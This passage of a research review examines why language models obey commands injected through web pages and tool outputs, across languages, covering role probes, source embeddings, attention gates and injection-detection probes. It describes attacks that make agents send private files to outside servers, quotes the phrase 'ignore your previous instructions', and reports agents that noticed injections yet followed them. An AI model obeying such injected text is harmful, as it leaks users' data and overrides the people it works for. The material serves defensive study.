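The best models in the study had almost no gap to close, even without this training. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B each gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the translated requests, though GPT-OSS-20B also refused 31.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 3.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. Other models had a large gap. Olmo-3.1-32B refused every original English request but gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the translated ones, while Llama-3.3-70B was less safe in English (13.0% harmful answers) than in translation (5.3%).

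For refusal, then, a language doesn't need its own safety examples to benefit from safety training. This weakens the simplest form of the coverage explanation, though it may still hold for languages such as Zulu, where protection transferred poorly.

### Refusing harmful requests and ignoring the wrong source

The right response to a command depends on what it asks for and on who sent it.

| | From the user | From a web page |
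|---|---|---|
| Harmless command | Carry it out | Ignore it |
| Harmful command | Refuse | Ignore it |

Refusal training normally uses only requests from the user, so the model learns to tell harmful commands from harmless ones but gets no practice in telling users from web pages. A model that learned the first distinction perfectly could still obey a web page that tells it to say "Hacked!", because every harmless command in its training was one it should carry out. The harmless requests that developers add to prevent excessive refusals might make this worse, because they reward the model for complying.

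In *Hidden in Memory*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved much like a model that judges commands partly by their content. Without a defence, it stored false entries about preferences and beliefs roughly ten times as often as entries meant to change an agent's actions, many of which were plainly dangerous. Both kinds came from untrusted documents, so the source cannot explain the difference. The paper suggests that safety training may explain Claude's resistance to the dangerous entries, since that resistance remained comparatively strong when the software imitated other companies' more permissive products.

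Claude could also take the source into account when told to, as both rates fell to zero with the optimised rule about outside content in its system prompt. Without a defence, GPT-5.4 showed almost no difference between the two kinds of entry, so not every model screens memories by content in this way.

If refusal training mainly teaches a model to judge content, better refusal in Swahili should help against an injected order to steal data but do little against one to recommend a brand of drink. Most of the conflicts Moon and colleagues tested are harmless, such as a choice between two output formats. Their results could therefore stay the same even if developers made refusal equally reliable in every language.

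Comparing languages within existing models would not settle whether the two skills are linked. A model that understands little Zulu may give few harmful answers and follow few injected commands for the same reason. A better test would take a model before and after the template training and give it harmless commands in trained and held-out languages, once in a web page and once as a request from the user. The possible results would have different meanings:

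| What refusal training taught the model | Obeys the command in a web page | Obeys the same command from the user |
|---|---|---|
| To judge content only | As often as before | As often as before |
| To be warier of everything | Less often | Less often |
| To weigh the source | Less often | As often as before |

Only the last result would link refusal to the boundary between instructions and data. If it also appeared in the held-out languages, the evidence that refusal spreads across languages would be evidence that resistance to injection can spread too.

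A test in the opposite direction would also be useful. Wallace and colleagues found that teaching a model to rank sources made it more resistant to jailbreaks, but they didn't report whether this held across languages. Researchers could train one copy of a model on refusals in Portuguese and another on harmless injections in Portuguese, then test both copies on harmful requests and harmless injections in Hindi. If each copy improved only at the skill it was trained on, developers would need to test the two skills separately in every language.

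## How models represent who is speaking: the role-probe experiments

A model may follow an injected command because it misclassifies the command as the user's, or it may correctly identify the command as web page text and follow it anyway. Both failures produce the same output, so attack success rates can't be used to tell them apart. Ye and colleagues examined models' internal activations and concluded that the cause is usually misclassification, because models infer who is speaking largely from how a text sounds and only weakly from its role tag. If so, a command's language could also affect whom the model identifies as the speaker, and a command in the user's own language might be the most convincing. Nobody appears to have tested this inference about language.

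### Training a probe on the tags alone

If a linear probe for roles is trained to tell user tokens from tool tokens in ordinary conversations, the text inside user tags will differ in style as well as in its tag, because it reads like questions and requests. The probe might then learn to recognise requests instead of the effect of the tag.

Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the text the same and changing only the tag. For each model, they took 250 passages of web text that were not part of any conversation. They made five copies of each passage and put each copy inside a different set of tags: system, user, reasoning (the model's private working before it answers), assistant or tool. They added filler text so that a passage's position in the sequence would not reveal its role. They then ran all 1,250 sequences through the model and recorded its activations for the passage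 tokens, leaving out the tags. Every word appears equally often in all five versions, so any difference the probe finds must come from the tag rather than from meaning or style.

For a token with activations $h$, the probe calculates the probability of each role $r$:

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_k e^{w_k \cdot h + b_k}}$$

Training sets a direction $w_r$ and a constant $b_r$ for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness" and the probability of the tool role "Toolness".

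They first checked the probe on a real conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average for the reasoning role, while the user's messages scored 3% and the model's answers 5%. So the probe worked on conversations even though its training data contained none.

The reasoning still scored 83% for the reasoning role even without any tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. In the latter case, it scored only 2% for Userness. The style of the text had the same effect on the activations as the correct tag, and a stronger effect than the wrong tag.

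### User messages inside tool tags

An injected command usually reads like a user's message but sits inside tool tags. To reproduce that mismatch, Ye and colleagues took user messages from 200 real conversations and put them in tool tags. A model that relied on the tags would have shown Userness near zero and Toolness near 100%.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
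|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags had some effect. In Qwen3, average Userness was about 20 times average Toolness inside user tags and about 4 times inside tool tags. But even inside tool tags, the messages looked far more like user text than tool text in every model, and this persisted in the later layers.

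The probe results show that style and tags shift the model's activations in overlapping directions, and that style has the larger effect. Ye and colleagues argue that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representations, but the results do not quite establish this, because information about the true tag could survive in a direction that their probe does not measure. Zverev and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. They trained a different probe to separate instruction tokens from data tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts designed to rule out shortcuts such as telltale words. In versions of the model with standard embeddings, the probe could separate them reliably after several layers. A model may therefore encode the difference between instructions and data and still respond to the wrong cue.

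A more direct check would be to train a probe on user messages alone, half of them in user tags and half in tool tags. If the probe could distinguish the two halves, the model's activations would contain information about the tag that the style of the text does not overwrite.

### Userness and attack success

To test whether Userness affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 injection trials on an agent built on gpt-oss-20b. The agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. The command was always the same, but the text immediately around it came in 212 versions, which changed how much the command looked like a user's. The team measured the Userness of the command alone, before the agent had written anything.

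Attacks succeeded in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest, with a nearly steady rise in between. Some versions of the surrounding text claimed a source for the command, and those claims might have affected success for reasons other than Userness, so Ye and colleagues also fitted a regression that controlled for the claimed source. Userness still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01. A rise of 10 percentage points in Userness corresponded to multiplying the odds of a successful attack by about $e^{0.601}$, or 1.8.

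The probes also had some success predicting whether gpt-oss-20b would follow the system message or the user message when the two conflicted. Across 160 ordinary conflicts, the ratio of the system score to the user score predicted the model's choice with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens in the prompt.

This is good evidence that Userness correlates with obedience, but weaker evidence that it causes obedience. Ye and colleagues came closest to testing causation in a separate experiment with 626 jailbreak attempts, in which they rewrote the attacks in a different style but kept the argument. The rewritten attacks looked much less like the role they had imitated, and their success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This shows that style matters, but rewriting a text changes many things inside the model at once, and Ye and colleagues did not adjust the role directions themselves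 to see whether behaviour changed.

The experiments by Ye and colleagues are also narrow. The probes cover four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the 1,000 agent trials used only one of them. A linear probe works only if the model represents the roles along separate directions, and they note that gpt-oss-20b does this unusually well. They also acknowledge that the leading commercial models now mostly resist the jailbreak, but suspect that these models have learned to distrust text that sounds like reasoning rather than to identify its source.

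### Tests on other models

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted role probes to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. They measured how much an outside text resembled a system message, and used that score to tell 2,000 injections from 1,000 harmless texts. The AUROC for injections that the model obeyed was 0.822 on Qwen and 0.802 on Gemma, compared with 0.631 and 0.757 for injections that failed. Successful attacks looked more like system messages than failed ones did in these models too, although the gap on Gemma was small.

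A method that measured how far the model's attention moved away from the user's task did better on successful attacks, scoring 0.949 and 0.887. Role confusion, at least in this adapted form, is therefore not the best available predictor of obedience.

Authority may also pass through more than one internal feature. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of conflicting constraints and trained probes to predict which one it would obey. Some pairs set a system message against a user message. In others, both constraints were in the user's message, but one came from a more authoritative source, such as a chief executive instead of an intern. The directions that predicted obedience in system-user conflicts were distinct from those for social authority. This is compatible with Ye and colleagues' findings, because Zeng's probes predict a decision at the end of the prompt, while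 theirs read the apparent source of each token. But Zeng's result suggests that an injected command could gain authority without looking any more like user text.

### Adding a source vector to every token

If models give role tags too little weight, developers could mark the source on every token instead. A tag takes up only a few tokens, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that its signal is likely to fade over a long text. Their method adds a second vector to each token's embedding. For a token $x$ from source $s$, the model starts from:

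$$e = E_x + S_s$$

During instruction tuning, the model learns one vector $S_s$ for each of four sources: system, user, outside data and its own output. Every token in an email then shifts by the same amount in the same direction.

Wu and colleagues tuned Llama-2-13B on instructions that contained no attacks. The model resisted 50.6% of injections on average with special tokens marking where the data began and ended, and 66.4% with the added vectors. Against the most effective type of attack, the vectors raised resistance from 7.2% to 40.4%. When the training data did include attacks, the model resisted 99.2% of familiar ones with the special tokens alone, which left little room for the vectors to improve the result. The vectors still helped when the attacker placed the text differently, raising resistance from 82.9% to 90.3%.

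Wu and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters in single-turn conversations, and they acknowledge that the method offers limited protection against attackers who adapt to it. Zverev and colleagues later found much smaller benefits in six models, where adding source vectors lowered the average success rate of indirect injections by at most about 2 percentage points. The benefit may be small because the distinction between instructions and data fades in later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B with source vectors, their probe could separate the two perfectly at the start, but in later layers it was only about as accurate as in the standard model.

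### Rotating the data tokens

ASIDE, Zverev and colleagues' method, adds nothing to the embeddings of data tokens but turns each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees:

$$(a, b) \rightarrow (-b, a)$$

The rotation turns each pair $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$, so $(3, 1)$ becomes $(-1, 3)$. The new vector has the same length as the old one and is at a right angle to it, because $a \times (-b) + b \times a = 0$. Every token therefore has an instruction version and a data version at right angles to each other. All data tokens rotate in the same way, so the distances between them don't change. If "send" was close to "post" before the rotation, it still is afterwards, and the model can reuse what it learned about their meanings.

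Separation between instructions and data improved least on Llama 2 7B and most on Mistral 7B. At the first layer, a probe on the rotated version of Llama 3.1 8B could already tell instructions from data perfectly, and this model kept the clearest separation in later layers. Zverev and colleagues also trained a probe to recognise text that the model represents as an instruction. When instructions were hidden in the data, this probe responded to 39% of their tokens in the standard model and 15% in the rotated version.

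They then ran the kind of causal test that the role-probe experiments lack. With the same model and the same text, they used unrotated embeddings for the hidden instruction only, and the model followed it almost twice as often. At least in a model trained this way, the internal mark of a text's source affects whether the model follows instructions in that text.

ASIDE has proved hard to transfer to a newer model. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, tried several ways of adapting it to GPT-OSS-20B, and every version lost the ability to call tools. The adapted model completed only 10% of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents, and almost none on three other tests.

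### Reducing attention to outside text

Shilov and colleagues leave the embeddings alone and change how much attention the model pays to each source. Attention is the step in which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the current one. A model has many attention heads, which do this separately. If a head gives token $j$ a score $z_j$, its share of the attention with the new method is:

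$$a_j = \frac{\sigma(g_j)\, e^{z_j}}{\sum_k \sigma(g_k)\, e^{z_k}}$$

The gate $\sigma(g_j)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token's source. Suppose a head would have divided its attention equally between a user's request and a command injected through a web page. With a gate of 1 for the user and 0.1 for the web page, the request gets 91% of that attention and the command gets 9%. Each head learns its own gates, so some heads can filter out the page's instructions while others still use its content.

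The strongest automated attacks of one type succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B without the gates and 10% of the time with them. But the gates made the models less useful on some tests. Llama-3.3-70B completed 18.3% of the tasks on one benchmark for agents, down from 33.7%. GPT-OSS-20B warned users about injected instructions in emails in 3.1% of cases, down from 11.0%.

Shilov and colleagues applied role probes to GPT-OSS-20B with and without the gates. Without the gates, the model did not reliably represent tool outputs as tool text. Adding them made this representation much more reliable and lowered the Userness of injected commands. This supports the role-confusion account more strongly than another correlation between attacks would, because the experiment changed only the model and kept the text the same. But reduced attention could lower both Userness and obedience without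 one causing the other.

None of these three methods has published results outside English, and the teams trained them largely on English instructions. The marks do not depend on language: ASIDE would rotate a Hindi web page exactly as it rotates an English one, and the gates would reduce attention to both by the same factor. But we don't know whether a model that learned to use such a mark in English would use it equally well in Hindi. The success of the Portuguese-trained defensive tokens in other languages is a hopeful sign. However, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that finite training cannot ensure identical treatment of every text with the same meaning, and translations are an example of such texts.

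### What role confusion would predict about language

Ye and colleagues report no comparison between languages, so everything their account implies about language is inference.

People usually write to an assistant in one language throughout a conversation. A model could therefore learn that text in the language of the user's earlier messages probably comes from the user. Kim and Lee's probes suggest that it has the information to learn this, though *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) cautions that a model may not use the information a probe can find.

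If language does serve as a cue, the evidence about a token's source might combine roughly like this:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{user})}{P(\text{tool})} = \text{tag} + \text{style} + \text{language match}$$

The tool tag makes an injected command look less like the user's text to the model, while the style of a request makes it look more like the user's text. Matching the user's language would add to this resemblance. An English command should therefore look more like the user's text than its Hindi translation does when the user speaks English, and less like it when the user speaks Hindi.

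Suppose that translating a command out of the user's language lowered its Userness by 10 points. If Userness had the same effect on obedience as in the regression from the agent trials, an attack that had worked half the time would then work about 35% of the time.

Alternatively, models might associate English with users, whatever language the current user writes in, because so many user messages in training were in English. This makes the same prediction as the language-match explanation for English speakers but the opposite one for Hindi speakers, since an English command on a web page would seem more like the user's than a Hindi one would. The Language Boundary Effect fits the language-match explanation better, because models resisted commands in tool outputs better when the language differed from the user's, both for English users facing Hindi and for Hindi users facing English. But that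 effect concerns obedience, and its other possible causes are unrelated to who seems to be speaking.

Translation could also lower Userness without language itself being a cue. In Ye and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, replacing one common two-word phrase cut the success rate from 61% to 42%. A translation replaces every phrase, so a command might no longer resemble user text because the model learned that resemblance from English wording. A Hindi translation that used phrases typical of Hindi users might restore the resemblance.

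Language could also affect the system role through the number of tokens. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the input looked like a system message whether or not it had system tags, and the resemblance faded with distance. When Ye and colleagues put a real system message 100 tokens into the input, its system score was only about 5%. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, an operator's rules that take 60 tokens in English would take about 300 in Odia, so most of the Odia rules would fall where text no longer looks like a system message. If this effect holds across languages, the extra tokens could weaken an operator's authority even in a model that understands Odia well. However, prompt length was a poor predictor in the 160 conflicts, which suggests that the effect on behaviour may be modest.

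Attack success rates alone cannot confirm any of these predictions, because how well models follow instructions also varies with language. In *Imperative Interference* (2026), switching from English to Spanish lowered a Claude Haiku model's adherence to a set of instructions by 13.8% and raised a Mistral model's by 8.5%. The effect also varied from one instruction to the next.

### Role probes in several languages

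No published study appears to have run role probes on the same text in several languages. Gupta and Tembey include some non-English texts in their data, such as a passage of Jordanian labour law in Arabic, but they don't report results by language. The English and Chinese probes in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) detect whether an injection is present, not who seems to be speaking.

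The experiment would be fairly easy with an open model. Researchers could take professional translations of neutral web text, wrap each version in the five sets of tags, and train a probe on the English versions alone. If the probe identified the tags equally well around Hindi text, the tags would have much the same effect in both languages. If it failed, researchers would need to train a second probe on Hindi. The tags would have a different effect in Hindi if that probe succeeded. If it failed too, that would suggest the tags have little effect in Hindi, and would be the most direct evidence yet of a weaker boundary in one language.

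They could then put the same command in tool tags and vary both its language and the user's. These invented Userness scores show what the results could reveal:

| Language of the user | English command | Hindi command |
|---|---|---|
| English | 60% | 45% |
| Hindi | 55% | 50% |

Commands in the user's language average 55% and commands in the other language 50%, so matching the user's language adds 5 points. English commands average 57.5% and Hindi ones 47.5%, so English adds 10 points on average across the two users. In this example, both matching the user's language and being in English act as cues, and the English command would still score slightly higher than the Hindi one for a Hindi-speaking user. Each language should have several wordings of the command, some written by native speakers.

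Researchers could test whether the cue affects behaviour by keeping the text fixed and shifting the model's activations for the injected command along the direction that distinguishes Hindi from English. If Userness and obedience both rose as the activations moved toward the user's language, the model would be using language to help decide which commands to obey. If only Userness rose, the probe would be detecting a difference that does not affect whether the model obeys.

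## English and Chinese: does an internal signal of injection carry across languages?

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes to detect whether a model had just read an injected command. A probe trained in English worked nearly as well in Chinese, and vice versa. The model may encode injections similarly in both languages, but the probes may also rely on cues that translation doesn't change, such as how far the conversation has progressed.

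### A Chinese copy of AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates an agent working for a user in four applications: a bank, an office workspace, the messaging service Slack and a travel-booking service. Dong and colleagues translated the users' text and the contents of the tools, presumably including the injected commands, into Chinese. They kept the structure of the tasks, tools and injections the same, and ran Qwen3-8B as the agent in both the English and Chinese versions.

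Each time the agent was about to act, they recorded its activations just before it began its reply. They labelled the moment positive if the latest tool result contained an injection, and negative otherwise. The probes trained on 8 combinations of application, attack and system prompt. The test used 16 others in which all three were new, with about 31,000 moments in each language. These are the AUROC scores:

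| Language of the training data | Tested in English | Tested in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| Chinese | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.972 | 0.981 |

The scores for transfer between languages are best cases, because the team chose layer 25 of 36 based on its transfer scores on the test data. Layers 23 to 26 were the strongest for transfer in both directions, so layer 25 probably didn't score well just by chance. The Chinese-trained probe transferred better than the English-trained one in 31 of the 36 layers, and the team doesn't explain why.

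The agent also took different steps in the two languages, so in 2,797 of 23,654 matched moments (12%), the latest tool result contained an injection in one language but not in the other. The scores therefore mix the effect of language with the effect of the steps the agent took.

Qwen3-8B and Chinese are a favourable pair for this test. The model's developer trained it on a lot of English and Chinese text, and Chinese takes few tokens. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, found that the related model Qwen2.5 needs 1.07 tokens in Chinese for each English word, compared with 8.19 in Telugu. Good transfer to Chinese is therefore weak evidence that the signal would transfer to Telugu, or to Chinese in a model that reads it badly. The experiment also kept each conversation in one language, so it did not test a Chinese command in an English conversation.

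### What the probe predicts

Ye and colleagues' role probes estimate who each token seems to come from. Dong and colleagues' probe gives one score per turn, and that score can reflect any difference between turns with an injection and turns without one.

A model could represent every word of an email as tool output but fail to detect the command in it, which would give a correct role and a low injection score. It could also detect the command but represent it as the user's, which would give a high injection score and the wrong role. So an injection probe that transfers from English to Chinese does not show that the model's representation of who is speaking transfers too.

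Dong and colleagues investigated what their probes had picked up by starting the model's private reasoning with a question that made it choose between a statement and its negation. They then checked whether the probability the model gave the statement rose and fell with the probe's score, and whether that probability alone predicted injections. Of 128 statements, the best match for Qwen3-8B was that a tool output contained "a directive about how I should respond". That statement mentions a source as well as a command, so the signal may carry some information about source.

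The plainer statement that there was a risk of prompt injection ranked fourth for Qwen3-8B and 87th for Gemma-4-31B. Probes on different models seem to rely on different things, so a result for Qwen3-8B in Chinese may not hold for Gemma. Dong and colleagues caution that these matches are only correlations.

### Detecting an attack without resisting it

The signal is already present after pretraining. Dong and colleagues fed the same conversations to the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have only been pretrained, and probes on these models reached AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945 in English. If other languages are similar, pretraining text would largely determine whether a model can detect an injection, and later training would largely determine whether it acts on that detection.

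Qwen3-8B often doesn't defend itself after reading an injection, even when the probe flags it. Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify the model's reasoning and next action in 634 such turns. In 47.0% of them, the model recognised the risk in its reasoning but did not defend itself. In another 30.9%, it never mentioned a risk in its reasoning. Only 22.1% contained both a defensive judgement and a safe action.

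These turns come from two of the hardest settings, so the shares would be different in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 was also given only the reasoning and the action, without the user's request, which must have made some turns hard to judge. A turn without a defence did not always lead to a successful attack. The paper's figures imply that the attack eventually failed in the runs behind about 270 of the 634 turns, roughly twice as many as the 140 turns with a proper defence.

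Dong and colleagues then tried to make the model act on the signal. When the probe's score passed 0.5, their software began the model's reasoning with a reminder that it had just seen untrusted content and must not carry out tasks from it. Attack success on Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2% to 2.9%. But inserting the reminder at every turn, without any probe, cut it to 3.6%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the reminder itself, and the result does not show that the model had begun to use its own hidden signal. The probe helped by limiting the reminder to turns with high scores. Qwen3-8B completed 69.1% of ordinary tasks this way, compared with 54.3% with a reminder at every turn.

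A language could therefore have a weak boundary because the model fails to detect injections in it, or because the model detects them and obeys anyway. Let $d$ be the share of injected commands that the model detects, $a$ the share of detected commands that it follows, and $u$ the share of undetected commands that it follows. Among commands that the model is able to carry out, the share it follows is:

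$$f = d \times a + (1-d) \times u$$

These numbers are invented:

| Language | Detected ($d$) | Followed if detected ($a$) | Followed if undetected ($u$) | Followed overall ($f$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 20% | 80% | 26% |
| Language A | 45% | 20% | 80% | 53% |
| Language B | 90% | 50% | 80% | 53% |

Languages A and B have the same overall rate but need different remedies. A reminder triggered by a probe could help a lot in Language B, but in Language A it would often fail to appear because the model's activations would contain little for the probe to detect.

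Dong and colleagues do not report how often attacks succeeded in Chinese, so we cannot use their experiment to place Chinese in this table. If Qwen3-8B resists injections less well in Chinese than in English, and if the probes really detect injections, their high scores suggest that Chinese is more like Language B.

### Which clues survive translation

That proviso also matters in practice, because Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports this and shows how easily such a probe can score well for the wrong reasons. Kale and Vishwanath used Dong and colleagues' method to train probes on six models. They also trained a classifier without access to the text or the model's activations. Its only inputs were seven numbers describing the position in the conversation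 and the lengths of the prompt and tool outputs.

The seven numbers alone reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96 on applications left out of training. AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make the tool result longer, so position and length reveal them. Dong and colleagues' scores for transfer between languages, 0.940 and 0.953, fall within that range, although the two papers' test sets differ.

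Earlier, in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied an agent that reads web pages as images. Their probe detected malicious banners almost perfectly, but it did not reliably score them above gibberish banners in the same place and style. With only 20 test cases, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a related problem in detectors of malicious prompts, which can learn to recognise the dataset a prompt comes from and then do much worse on prompts from a new dataset.

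Dong and colleagues respond to the warning by showing that more training data narrowed the gap between training and test scores, which suggests less reliance on quirks of the training set. This does not rule out reliance on position or length, because those clues are equally useful in both sets.

Most of these clues would also survive translation:

| Clue | After translation into Chinese |
|---|---|
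| Position in the conversation | Nearly unchanged, because the tasks and tools are the same |
| Length | Different token counts, but an added command still lengthens the result |
| Layout, such as a message block signed with the user's name | Kept, if the translation preserves the structure |
| The attacker's web and email addresses | Probably unchanged |
| English phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions" | Gone |

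The addresses are less of a concern here because the test used applications that the probes had not trained on. The Chinese test rules out a probe that works only by matching English phrases, but it cannot distinguish an understanding of injected commands shared across the two languages from a shared sense of timing and layout.

The English-trained probe transferred best to Chinese at layer 2, where the model has done very little processing. That result is easier to explain by position and layout than by understanding. The good transfer around layer 25 fits better with a representation of what the command means, though shallow clues can persist into later layers.

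Kale and Vishwanath also compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection, so a probe can't use position to tell the two apart. Dong-style probes still ranked the attack above its twin, with a median AUROC of 0.90 in new applications, so they had learned something about injections. But at the usual threshold of 0.5, they flagged 70% of the clean twins and 94% of harmless notices laid out like an attack.

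Adding clean twins and harmless notices to the training data cut those false alarms to 6% and 10%. For Qwen3-8B, the model in the Chinese experiment, the retrained probe also caught clearly more attacks in new applications at the same false-alarm rate on clean twins. That model therefore probably has a genuine internal signal of injection, at least in English.

The same fix would make the Chinese result much more convincing. Researchers could train a probe on English attacks and their clean twins, then test whether it ranks Chinese attacks above their clean twins. They should also train the seven-number classifier on English and test it on Chinese. If it also scored about 0.94, the original result would not be evidence of a shared signal.

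### Harder comparisons in more languages

Research on harmful requests suggests what such a test might find in languages with less training text. Balani and Panda describe a study of 23 languages by Aziz and colleagues, in which a signal of harmfulness found in high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well in low-resource ones, but refusals fell from 87.9% to 43.9%. Aziz and colleagues concluded that the models still detect harm in low-resource languages but have the wrong threshold for refusing, which would make those languages cases like Language B.

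Balani and Panda think the comparison was too easy, because its harmless requests looked nothing like the harmful ones. They trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B in English and tested it in nine other languages, once with unrelated harmless requests and once with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Some of the AUROCs were:

| Language | Unrelated harmless requests | Harmless requests that sound dangerous |
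|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Chinese | 0.999 | 0.964 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Results are much the same for all six languages on the easy comparison, but on the hard one they stay strong for Chinese and fall close to chance for Amharic. The pattern was similar on Aya-Expanse-8B. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself is weaker in low-resource languages, which would make Amharic a case like Language A.

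Translation errors may account for more of the drop than Balani and Panda allow. A request to "kill a process" on a computer is harmless in English, but a literal translation could make it about killing. They checked the translations by translating them back into English, and a literal translation back would restore the original wording and hide the error. Vietnamese and Telugu did about equally well on that check, but the drop was roughly ten times as large in Telugu, so something besides overall translation quality is probably involved.

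Languages that are split into more tokens tended to have larger drops in score, so this splitting is one possible cause. But a comparison of Hindi and Amharic is another sign that it is not the main one. Qwen2.5 uses about the same number of tokens per English word for both (5.3 for Hindi and 5.2 for Amharic), yet the score fell by only 0.07 in Hindi, compared with 0.42 in Amharic.

By analogy, an injection probe might survive a harder test in Chinese but not in Amharic.

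### Five signals that measure different things

Even a sound probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Gupta and Tembey compared their adapted role probes with four other internal signals on the same attacks. The first is Attention Tracker, which measures shifts in attention and outperformed the role probes on successful attacks. The second is PIShield, a probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones. The third is J-lens, which translates activations into words to show which concepts are active in the model. The fourth is Dong and colleagues' probe.

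The table gives the AUROC for telling attacks from harmless texts. It separates attacks that the model obeyed from attacks that failed.

| Signal | Qwen3.6, obeyed | Qwen3.6, failed | Gemma 4, obeyed | Gemma 4, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
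| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

PIShield and J-lens are better at detecting attacks that fail. Gupta and Tembey suggest that both respond to recognition of an attack, which is strongest when the attack is blatant and easy to reject. The other three are better at detecting attacks that work, perhaps because they respond to the outside text's influence on the reply.

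Part of that pattern could come from how the attacks were built. To get more successes, some failed attacks were rewritten with an added sentence telling the model to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling request. These rewritten attacks make up 41% of the successes on Gemma, so a detector sensitive to that sentence would appear good at spotting successful attacks. They make up only 7% on Qwen, where the split between the two groups is just as visible, so they can't explain all of it.

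Similarly, in BASIS, a study that Gupta and Tembey summarise, a detector that identified injections perfectly had an AUROC of only 0.707 for predicting which of them would succeed.

One signal is therefore not enough to compare languages. If PIShield scored as well in Hindi as in English, Hindi injections would be just as recognisable inside the model, but the model might still obey far more of them than English ones. Measuring recognition, influence and obedience together would show whether Hindi is more like Language A or Language B.

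### Does a multilingual model work in English?

If a model translated every text into English internally before processing it, a Chinese command would reach the later layers as an English one, and defences learned in English would apply to it. Some researchers have argued that models do this, mostly based on a method called the logit lens. It takes the activations from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the final layer's activations into a next-token prediction. In Llama 2, this often produces English words, even when the model is translating between two other languages.

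Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found that whether models seem to process other languages through English depends on the method used to test it. They applied several methods to the same activations in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The logit lens gave a lot of weight to English. A method that compares activations with typical activations for each language gave English much less weight and usually favoured the language of the text. The two methods often identified different languages, and there is no known right answer to check them against. English was also less prominent in more multilingual models such as Apertus. The evidence that models work through English is therefore too uncertain to predict that English defences will work in every language.

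Studies disagree about where in a model the differences between languages lie. Many earlier studies placed them mainly in the first and last layers, with the middle layers working on concepts that languages share. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, report them in every layer. Using activations from Llama 3.2 1B, a simple classifier could distinguish about 200 languages at every layer, with an average F1 score between 0.88 and 0.91. In the layers the paper highlights, at least 98% of the Portuguese, Spanish and French versions of the same sentences had activations closest to the average for their own language.

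Those scores may overstate how much the model uses the language of a text. Martins and Dunn averaged the activations over all of a sentence's tokens, and each token's activations probably retain some information about the token itself. A classifier could therefore recognise Portuguese from its words even if the model doesn't use the fact that the text is Portuguese.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) provides evidence that models use it. The researchers took the difference between a model's average activations for two languages and added it to the activations while the model answered a question. This often switched the language of the answer without changing its subject. Answers were scored out of 100 on a measure that combines being in the right language with being relevant. On Llama-3.1-8B, this method averaged 84.5, compared with 67.7 for an English instruction to answer in that language. It worked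 poorly for some languages with little training text, scoring 49.8 for Swahili and 8.5 for Tibetan.

*CLaS-Bench* found language-specific structure mostly in the later half of the model. This seems to contradict Martins and Dunn, but the two studies used different models and measures, and information can be recoverable at every layer while being more pronounced in some. Either way, the language of a text remains available to the model for most of its processing. A model could therefore use a change of language to tell sources apart, as Moon and colleagues suggest, even if it represents meaning in a form shared across languages.

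### Shared meaning and shared source

A shared representation of meaning lets a model carry out a command equally well in English and Chinese, and it should also help a defence that judges content. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a change to the activations that controls refusal carried over between English and Chinese, which suggests that the two languages share a representation of refusal. The model, LLaDA, was also trained mainly on those two languages and code.

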